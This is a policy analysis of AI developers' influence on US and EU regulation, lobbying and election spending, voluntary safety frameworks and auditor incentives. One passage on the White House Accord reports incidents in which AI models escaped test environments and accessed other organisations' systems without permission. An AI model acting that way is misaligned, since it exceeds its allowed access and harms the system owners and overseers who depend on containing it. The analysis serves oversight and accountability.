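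The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. Independent experts wrote it between late 2024 and July 2025, with comments from almost 1,000 participants. Model developers had separate workshops with the experts, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave the developers privileged access. The AI Accountability Lab says that the code grew weaker at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The lab cites a 2025 commentary for this claim and did not compare the drafts itself.

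The drafts do support part of the complaint. The first two put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, and the third moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer that identifies a systemic risk to fundamental rights must still deal with it, but has more discretion in deciding whether such a risk exists.

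Industry pressure is one plausible cause. In April 2025 the US government also pressed the Commission to abandon the code, and some of the experts may have thought that discrimination fitted better under other parts of the Act. Meta refused to sign the final version, so at least one large developer was not satisfied with the outcome.

### California's two bills

SB 1047 is the clearest example of a developer changing the text of an AI bill. Its sponsor, Wiener, introduced it in February 2024. On 23 July, Anthropic wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood and listed the amendments it wanted. On 15 August, a state assembly committee made several of them, including removing the planned agency and narrowing the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a disaster. Wiener acknowledged that the amendments responded to Anthropic and others in the industry, but said they did not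 include everything the company had asked for.

This proves influence, but capture also requires that the influence left the public worse off. Supporters of the original bill could say that penalties after a catastrophe come too late. Anthropic argued that the law should hold companies responsible for results and let them work out how to avoid harm. The amendments changed Anthropic's position, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs.

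OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Influence over a veto is much harder to trace because there is no new wording to compare with a company's letter. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it might give the public false confidence about smaller models. Several Californian members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, and some academics had also opposed the bill. The companies may have been decisive, but the public record doesn't show how much they influenced the decision.

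Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a measure to protect whistleblowers and create a public computing service. In July he added duties for developers, drawing on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after the veto. That version would have required independent audits from 2030. By early September the bill no longer included this requirement, and Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September.

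The experts' report had favoured outside assessment, so it provides the kind of baseline that Carpenter and Moss ask for. Dropping the audits moved the text away from that baseline. But a company's endorsement after the change does not show that the company asked for the change. An adviser would need a letter, or an account from someone who was in the negotiations, to connect the deletion to a particular developer.

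In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 lets the state accept an equivalent federal standard, but only for reporting serious incidents. This is a small part of what OpenAI requested, and the letter may not have influenced it.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Industry groups had campaigned against the bill for months, and a company that already had to comply with SB 53 would prefer a similar law in New York.

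Hochul had her own reasons to follow California. Two large states with the same rules could claim to be setting a national standard, and a similar law would be easier to defend against the charge that states were creating a patchwork of laws. That charge became more dangerous on 11 December, about a week before Hochul signed, when President Trump issued an executive order against differing state AI laws.

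The amendments did not all favour developers. They created an office for AI oversight within the state's Department of Financial Services and kept a duty to report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. A company that had dictated the text would probably not have asked for either. The evidence fits a bargain in which the industry got the largest concessions, but an adviser would need the governor's correspondence to know whether developers or the threat from Washington had more influence.

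### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the federal government early access to their most powerful models. The marketing trade site PPC Land reports that an earlier draft, published by Politico on 22 May, proposed a 90-day window. Trump postponed a late-May signing of that draft after the industry and Sacks objected, and the order he signed allows up to 30 days.

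The two texts are good evidence that the period changed, but the evidence about why is much weaker. PPC Land attributes its explanation to Craig McDonogh, founder of the consultancy Ethicore Advisors, and does not name any developer that asked for 30 days. If McDonogh is right, Sacks, one of the most prominent critics of regulatory capture, helped to shorten the government's review. Sacks is both a venture capitalist and a presidential adviser, so his objection could count either as industry pressure or as advice from within government.

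The cut may also be smaller than it looks. The signed order counts its 30 days back from the model's release to "trusted partners", a selected group who get it before the public does. If the draft counted back from public release, part of the apparent cut would come from the different reference date. Proving capture in this case would require comparing the two clauses in full and finding a company's request that predates the change.

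### What lobbying budgets show

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* adds up the federal lobbying disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia for July to September 2026. The three companies spent about $7.5m in total, 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37m since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

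Congress also had more AI legislation to lobby about, with at least 99 bills introduced by October. The disclosures don't separate a company's support for a bill from its opposition, so the total doesn't show how much was spent against regulation. Some of Anthropic's spending presumably went towards the stricter rules it has asked for. Nvidia sells chips and has other interests, such as export controls. Election records show that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was wrong when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

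### Election money for and against regulation

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on US elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and federal rules that override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25m each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial support from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave it $1m. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

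The published totals measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180m to political groups by late September. That total includes donors on both sides, and the groups need not spend all of it. AI super PACs spent $79m across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. The $250m figure in White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) covers both industries, and cryptocurrency accounted for $170m of it.

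The most expensive contest over AI was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1m against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First, which wanted more regulation, spent nearly twice as much, about $15m, to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network got quite the result it wanted.

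This money can't have bought the amendments to the RAISE Act, because the primary took place six months after Hochul signed it. The threat of spending might have mattered more, since Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target in November 2025, while the bill was still on Hochul's desk. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who promote them. A legislator elsewhere who watched the race could have concluded either that writing an AI bill attracts $8m of hostile advertising or that it attracts $15m of support.

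Leading the Future's preferred candidate also lost in the competitive general-election race on which it spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8m to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Most Republicans whom either network had backed in the closest races also lost.

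AI money may not have caused these defeats. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and many Republicans would have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democrats' win partly to voters' anger about data centres. The results show that an AI super PAC's support was not enough to protect a candidate.

A high overall win rate would not have shown much either, because most of the races were safe. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted only competitive races and found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve called by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7m on the losing side and $28.3m on the winning side. Much of this was crypto money, including the money spent on the largest loss, a Senate race in Ohio, so the figures are better evidence about industry super PACs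 in general than about AI.

By late October, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, by Sledge's count. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. But a group can also spend on candidates who are almost certain to win in order to gain their goodwill, and White describes crypto groups as doing this deliberately. Leading the Future spent about $10m in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20m left. Many of those candidates will sit in the Congress that next considers federal override. An adviser who wants to know whether the spending bought influence should keep a list of them and compare the amendments they propose with what Leading the Future and its donors have asked for.

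## Reading a voluntary framework for what it requires

Developers' influence over a text matters only if the text requires somebody to do something. A voluntary framework is a set of safety promises that no law compels a company to make or keep. It can run to many pages and leave its signatories free to carry on as before, or it can commit them to something specific and expensive. An adviser can tell which by asking the same seven questions about each promise.

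1. Who must act? A promise by "the industry" lets each company wait for the others.
2. What act would break the promise? If nobody can describe a breach, nobody can prove one.
3. At what threshold does it apply? The company may owe nothing until a model reaches a certain size or ability, and it may be the one that measures this.
4. By what date must the company act?
5. Who checks, and what can they see?
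6. What follows a breach?
7. Who may rewrite the promise, and must they give reasons?

Suppose a developer promises to "test advanced models thoroughly". That answers only the first question. The developer could instead promise to have an outside laboratory run a named test before the release of any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and to publish the result within 30 days. That answers the first five questions reasonably well, but the developer could still skip the test without penalty or withdraw the promise the day before a release.

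Precision lets outsiders find out whether a company kept its promise, but it doesn't make the promise valuable, since a company can be precise about something trivial.

### The Accord, clause by clause

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential documents, has the text, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it.

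Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not. The text makes every company responsible for developing "its own technology" safely, so a signatory can't excuse a failure by pointing to its competitors. It then lists four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models. None of the layers includes a computing threshold or capability test for deciding which models count as frontier models.

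**Internal controls.** Each company is to run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. The monitoring covers "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". Almost any developer could say it already does this, because the text has no measure of "robust". The words "areas like" also leave each company to decide what else to monitor. Automated AI research, one of the four dangers in Amodei's June proposal, is not on the list.

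The same clause comes closest to naming a result, since the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Such incidents had already happened at three of the signatories. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. If a similar incident happened again, a critic could call it a breach. The company could reply that it had promised controls and had them in place, but that they failed this time. The Accord gives nobody the authority to decide between these readings.

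**An internal checking team.** The company must "empower" a team to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. A developer that already employs safety staff could probably comply by giving some of them this job. It matters what the team can do when managers disagree with it, such as whether it can delay a release, but the clause leaves that to the company.

An independent "auditor or evaluator" is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends to review 1% of its model's sessions for signs of misuse and does so, the control is operating as intended even if it misses nearly all misuse, and an auditor could truthfully give a favourable report. The clause also doesn't define independence, which depends on who pays the auditor and what the auditor may see.

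The Accord requires an independent committee of the company's directors to receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. The committee must also make sure that the company fixes the problems they identify. However, it is still part of the company whose conduct is in question.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. They could eventually define "robust" this way, but the companies that have to meet the standard would then be writing it.

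Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with harmful uses of AI, but he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission may be the federal body best placed to act, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers. It might have a case against a company that published a specific promise and broke it, but a promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to prove false.

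### What the December dates added

The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

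Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably audit against. A board committee could review compliance on the day the standards take effect, before an auditor has examined anything. A hurried timetable may explain this. Auditors who start early could also help the company write better standards, although they would later be judging their own advice.

Still, the dates make the Accord easier to check. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that has not hired one will have missed a deadline it agreed to. The table compares the Accord with California's SB 53.

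| Question | The Accord, with the December dates | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each of six signatories | Every large frontier developer |
| What would break it? | Having no team, auditor or standards; poor ones are hard to call a breach | Failing to publish a safety framework, to follow it or to report a serious incident |
| At what threshold? | "Frontier" models, with no figure | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500m of revenue for the full duties |
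| By what date? | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027; none for finishing an audit | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Who checks? | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and its board | State officials, with legal protection for whistleblowers |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing specified | Fines of up to $1m per violation |
| Who may rewrite it? | The signatories and the White House | The legislature; a company may revise its own framework if it publishes its reasons |

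SB 53 usefully lets the state enforce a company's own framework, but it also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A developer can now be fined for failing to provide a specific safeguard it promised, while one that promised only "appropriate" safeguards is fairly safe. When a framework becomes vaguer after such a law takes effect, the company may be limiting its legal exposure.

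Outsiders can apply these questions only to a framework they can read. Trump's June 2026 executive order called for a separate voluntary framework for early government access to powerful models. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to publish it. The advocacy group ARI and its allies wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release it (ARI, 2026). Until he does, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has followed the framework or what the developer got in return for joining.

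### The 2023 White House commitments

Most of the Accord's signatories had made similar promises before. On 21 July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nvidia and seven others joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have new models tested by their own staff and by outsiders before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to publish reports on what their models could and could not do.

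An easily overlooked threshold limited the commitments about particular models to those more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4. A company that trained a slightly weaker model had no obligations for it, however dangerous its use. The commitments had no deadlines or inspector, and they were meant to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into specific indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero and the other five averaging about 54%.

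A company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights, because Wang and colleagues could score only what was public, and companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of their security. But the company could have described its general approach or had an outsider confirm that it had one. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose, without being asked, how they meet each commitment, in a form others can verify.

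A high score isn't evidence that the commitment caused the conduct, because some companies were already testing their models and publishing reports in 2023. The study also measured disclosure, so the share of promises that companies kept could be higher or lower than the average score. That makes the average a poor reason to discount a new offer.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

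On paper this went further than the 2023 commitments, since each company promised to stop in some circumstances. But each company also set its own thresholds, so it largely controlled whether it would ever have to stop. The deadline was the most effective part. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, which left eight of the 20 signatories without one. Anyone could make that count, but judging whether a company had adequately protected its model weights took a research team and still left doubts.

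A company can also meet a deadline in form only. On 10 February 2025, as the Paris summit opened, xAI published an eight-page document marked as a draft. The draft applied to future models that xAI was not yet developing. The company said it would issue a revised version within three months, but missed that date and published one in August. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, drew attention to the missed date, but xAI faced no penalty.

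Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how much can depend on the meaning of "release". The company made the model available to the public in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had labelled the early version "experimental" and maintained that it was honouring its public promises. A better drafted promise would have defined release as the moment when people outside the company could use the model.

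### How outsiders grade company frameworks

Because companies wrote the Seoul frameworks themselves, their quality varies widely. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues graded 12 of them against 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Few companies had put a number on the risk they would accept or said how capable a model would have to be for them to pause development.

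AI companies can't yet estimate risks as well as aircraft manufacturers can, so nobody should expect a score near 100%. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks. Immature science therefore can't explain the gap between 35% and 52%.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, has expert reviewers grade companies on their conduct as well as their documents. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, the highest grade awarded, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans. Because the Institute takes a side on regulation, it is worth reading the reasons for each grade. Such grades also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its framework two months after the index was published.

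### How Anthropic's framework changed

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any government had asked for one. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. More capable models would reach higher levels and need stronger safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training if the safeguards weren't ready. Judged by the seven questions, this was an unusually good promise, because outsiders could say what would count as breaking it.

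The company has revised the policy several times. The revisions need separate judgements.

| Revision | What changed | Anthropic's explanation | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Regular testing every six months, previously three | Shorter intervals led to rushed tests | Later warnings, possibly from better tests |
| May 2025 | The security standard for level 3 stopped covering sophisticated insiders | Such attackers fell outside what level 3 was meant to stop | Looser |
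| February 2026 | No promise to pause regardless of what competitors do | Pausing alone would not make the world safer | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular public reports on risk, some with outside review | Outsiders should be able to examine its reasoning | Stronger, if the reviewers are free to criticise |

An adviser can classify a revision by looking for conduct that would have violated the old text but is allowed under the new one. If there is any, the company has loosened the promise. The adviser can then check whether another part of the policy now covers the same danger, and whether the company changed the rule before or after it became inconvenient.

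The longer testing interval is the best example of a change that made a promise workable. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had not used standard techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Poor testing is a bigger problem than late testing, so allowing more time for tests could improve safety. But models improve a great deal in six months, so the longer interval is justified only if the later tests were better.

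The change to the security standard looks worse because of its timing. Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied level 3 safeguards. Defending against a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard, and the company may have been right that the original standard was too demanding for that level. But Anthropic had set the standard itself, and changed it just before it was due to apply.

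The February 2026 revision removed the policy's central promise. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. It added that testing often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that no single company could implement the strongest security measures alone, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped. *Time* reported that the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

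These reasons are serious, and they match the collective-action problem that makes a company want a binding rule. But they also applied in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors and could have included the exception. Customers, recruits and officials had more than two years to rely on the stronger version. Seven months after Anthropic dropped it, Amodei asked governments to slow everyone down. A sincere company might well do that after finding it could not keep the promise alone, and so might a company that wanted its competitors under the same limit.

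OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly disclose the adjustment. Stating this exception openly is more honest than making an unconditional promise that the company would abandon under pressure, but it means a reckless competitor could lead OpenAI to relax its own safeguards.

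In each of these cases the company could rewrite its own promise. At Anthropic, the board has had to approve changes, after consultation with a trust that helps choose directors. Since January, SB 53 has also required large developers that materially change their frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not let California reject the change.

### The case for voluntary frameworks

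Voluntary frameworks are quick to adopt. Trump and the six companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's September essay, whereas the EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Laws can also go out of date before they pass. Duball quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the findings of an earlier congressional task force on AI.

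The Accord was signed quickly, but its deadlines were added only 65 days later, and it has yet to produce an audit. It still moved faster than Congress, which has passed no comparable law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president welcomed the Accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. For now, the realistic alternative to the Accord may be no federal framework at all.

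Companies can also learn from a voluntary promise. If a 2023 statute had required tests every three months, developers might still be running rushed tests while they waited for an amendment. Anthropic changed its own testing interval after about 13 months. A company may learn something by revising its framework, but legislators and others benefit only if it also publishes what went wrong, as Anthropic did about its late tests.

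The most persuasive argument for a voluntary framework is that it can serve as a draft for a law, as developers' own safety frameworks did for SB 53. The Accord acknowledges that putting its measures into law may eventually make sense. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the Accord as a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. Congress can also work from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June that has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection.

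Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejects this approach. In remarks quoted by Duball, he said that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers would reduce the danger. A voluntary pact can hinder all three if it leads legislators to believe that the problem is under control. The Accord's supporters already disagree about whether more is needed. Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg called it a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, which Basu took to mean that the job was done.

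Turning the Accord's audit clause into law would take much more drafting. A statute might require any developer above a computing threshold to send a named agency an outside auditor's report by a fixed date each year. The auditor would judge the developer's controls against published standards rather than against the developer's own intentions. The agency could fine a company for not sending a report, and only the legislature could change the duty. Some companies described the Accord as a first step, and an adviser can ask them which of these terms they would accept.

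## Judging whether an audit can find and report failure

The Accord's six signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors. Whether an auditor would find and report a serious failure depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, which criteria the auditor applies, how much it may examine and for how long, who may publish the findings, and whether anyone checks the auditor's work.

### Why leniency can pay

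Suppose a developer pays an auditor $2m a year under a five-year contract, worth $10m in all. Soon after starting, the auditor finds that an important safeguard does not work. Reporting the failure carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, an expected loss of $5m. Giving the developer a false pass carries a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $20m in fines and lost business, an expected loss of $1m. On average, the auditor is $4m better off giving the false pass.

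In general, honest reporting pays when

d × P > q × F

where d is the chance that someone discovers a false pass, P the penalty for it, q the chance that an adverse report ends the contract, and F the fees at stake. With these figures, d would have to exceed 25%.

A regulator can change either side of the inequality. If it assigns auditors at random and the developer can't dismiss them, q falls to zero and the $5m loss disappears. If an independent body repeats part of the auditor's work and raises the chance of discovery to 30%, a false pass costs $6m.

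| Arrangement | Expected cost of an adverse report | Expected cost of a false pass | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the auditor, no rechecks | $5m | $1m | False pass, by $4m |
| Random assignment only | none | $1m | Honest report, by $1m |
| Rechecks only | $5m | $6m | Honest report, by $1m |
| Both | none | $6m | Honest report, by $6m |

The table makes either measure look sufficient alone because it leaves out the cost of doing the work. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor $500,000 a year more than a superficial one that will find nothing, or $2.5m over the contract. With random assignment alone, the auditor saves $2.5m by not looking and risks only $1m. With rechecks alone, a superficial audit saves $2.5m of work and avoids the $5m loss, and the $7.5m total exceeds the $6m at risk. Thorough work is the more profitable choice only when both measures are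 in place, by $3.5m.

Penalties also have a limit, because raising a fine beyond what an auditor can pay does not deter it further. An auditor that earns $2m a year may not have $20m to lose, and if so, only a higher chance of discovery would add to the deterrent.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a scheme set up by the state's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to have an auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anybody checked the results. The formal rules were otherwise strict. Auditors needed scientific degrees and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports.

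Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

| | Old system | Trial system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
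| Who paid? | The plant | A central pool |
| Average fee | About $480 | About $900 |
| Rechecks | Very little oversight | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors in the second year |

Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the trial, cost roughly $800. Many auditors who charged the old fee of $480 therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported.

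Near the end of the second year, technicians from independent engineering colleges rechecked plants in both groups. Auditors had reported 7% of the old-system plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the technicians found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of these plants just inside the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, while the technicians found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

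The trial system cut such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the trial, so better auditors joining the trial can't explain the result. This is encouraging because the psychologist Max Bazerman and his co-authors had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But incentives did not remove the problem entirely. Auditors in the trial still placed 39% of plants just inside the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

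Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the improvement was in water pollution. This finding is less secure because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

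Those plants had the most to fear from the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. Honest audits could change what plants did because the regulator was ready to act on them. A developer that receives a bad report under the Accord faces no comparable penalty, so the report would have to embarrass the company or persuade its board to act.

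Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found that auditors reported sharply higher pollution once the accuracy payments began, which is some evidence that the payments worked, but that comparison was not randomised. They also argue that the measures depend on one another. Random assignment, for instance, achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

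Parts of an AI audit would suit this approach well. A second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model, just as a technician can take another sample from the same chimney. A judgement about whether managers listen to their safety staff would be harder to recheck.

### Credit ratings and vehicle inspections

Evidence from finance supports the same conclusion. "Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?" (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors. Moody's ratings were higher until 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging the companies too and raised its ratings to match. It did so only for bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or came from weaker borrowers.

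Duflo and colleagues cite two further studies. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency that rated collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of loans). The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

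A gap between two agencies' ratings can't by itself show which agency is wrong, since investors who already own a bond may not want it downgraded either. Griffin and Tang's result is more persuasive on that point because later events supported the stricter team.

Evidence from vehicle inspections suggests that more competition among auditors would make audits worse when the customer chooses the auditor. In "Customer-Driven Misconduct" (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose customers whose vehicles they failed.

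The study was not an experiment, and vehicles in areas with many stations may differ from those elsewhere. But the lost customers are what one would expect if drivers were looking for lenient stations. Restrictions on prices probably made this worse, because a station that can't undercut its neighbours has to attract drivers in some other way. The Gujarat trial also fixed the fee, but plants couldn't choose their auditors, so auditors gained nothing by pleasing them.

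### When a company decides whether it needs an audit

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a mandatory audit can fail before it begins. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test those tools for racial and gender bias. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody can say how many of the other employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would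 need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of a tool. The study calls this "null compliance" because a missing report doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law.

Nearly all the published reports gave a ratio above 0.8. The ratio compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool advances 50% of men and 38% of women, the ratio is 0.76, and US practice treats anything below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The high ratios might mean that the tools were fair, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer with a bad result had good reason to keep it private. The fine for one continuous violation is at most $547,500 a year, while publishing evidence of bias could expose the employer to a much more expensive lawsuit.

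The city did not enforce the law well either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The audit covered the two years to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city had found one violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The comptroller's office said in a newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit.

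The difference between one and 17 suggests that more careful checking would have helped even under the law as written. But an employer may still answer a "potential" violation by saying that the law never covered its tool.

A law could narrow this gap by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed explanation of why it does not need one. Filing nothing would then be a violation, and officials could check the explanations. The same approach would work for frontier developers. Under the Accord, which sets no threshold, a company can leave a model out without telling anybody. A law could require each developer to list its most capable models, including those it uses only internally, and state which ones the auditor did not examine.

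### What different audits of a frontier developer can find

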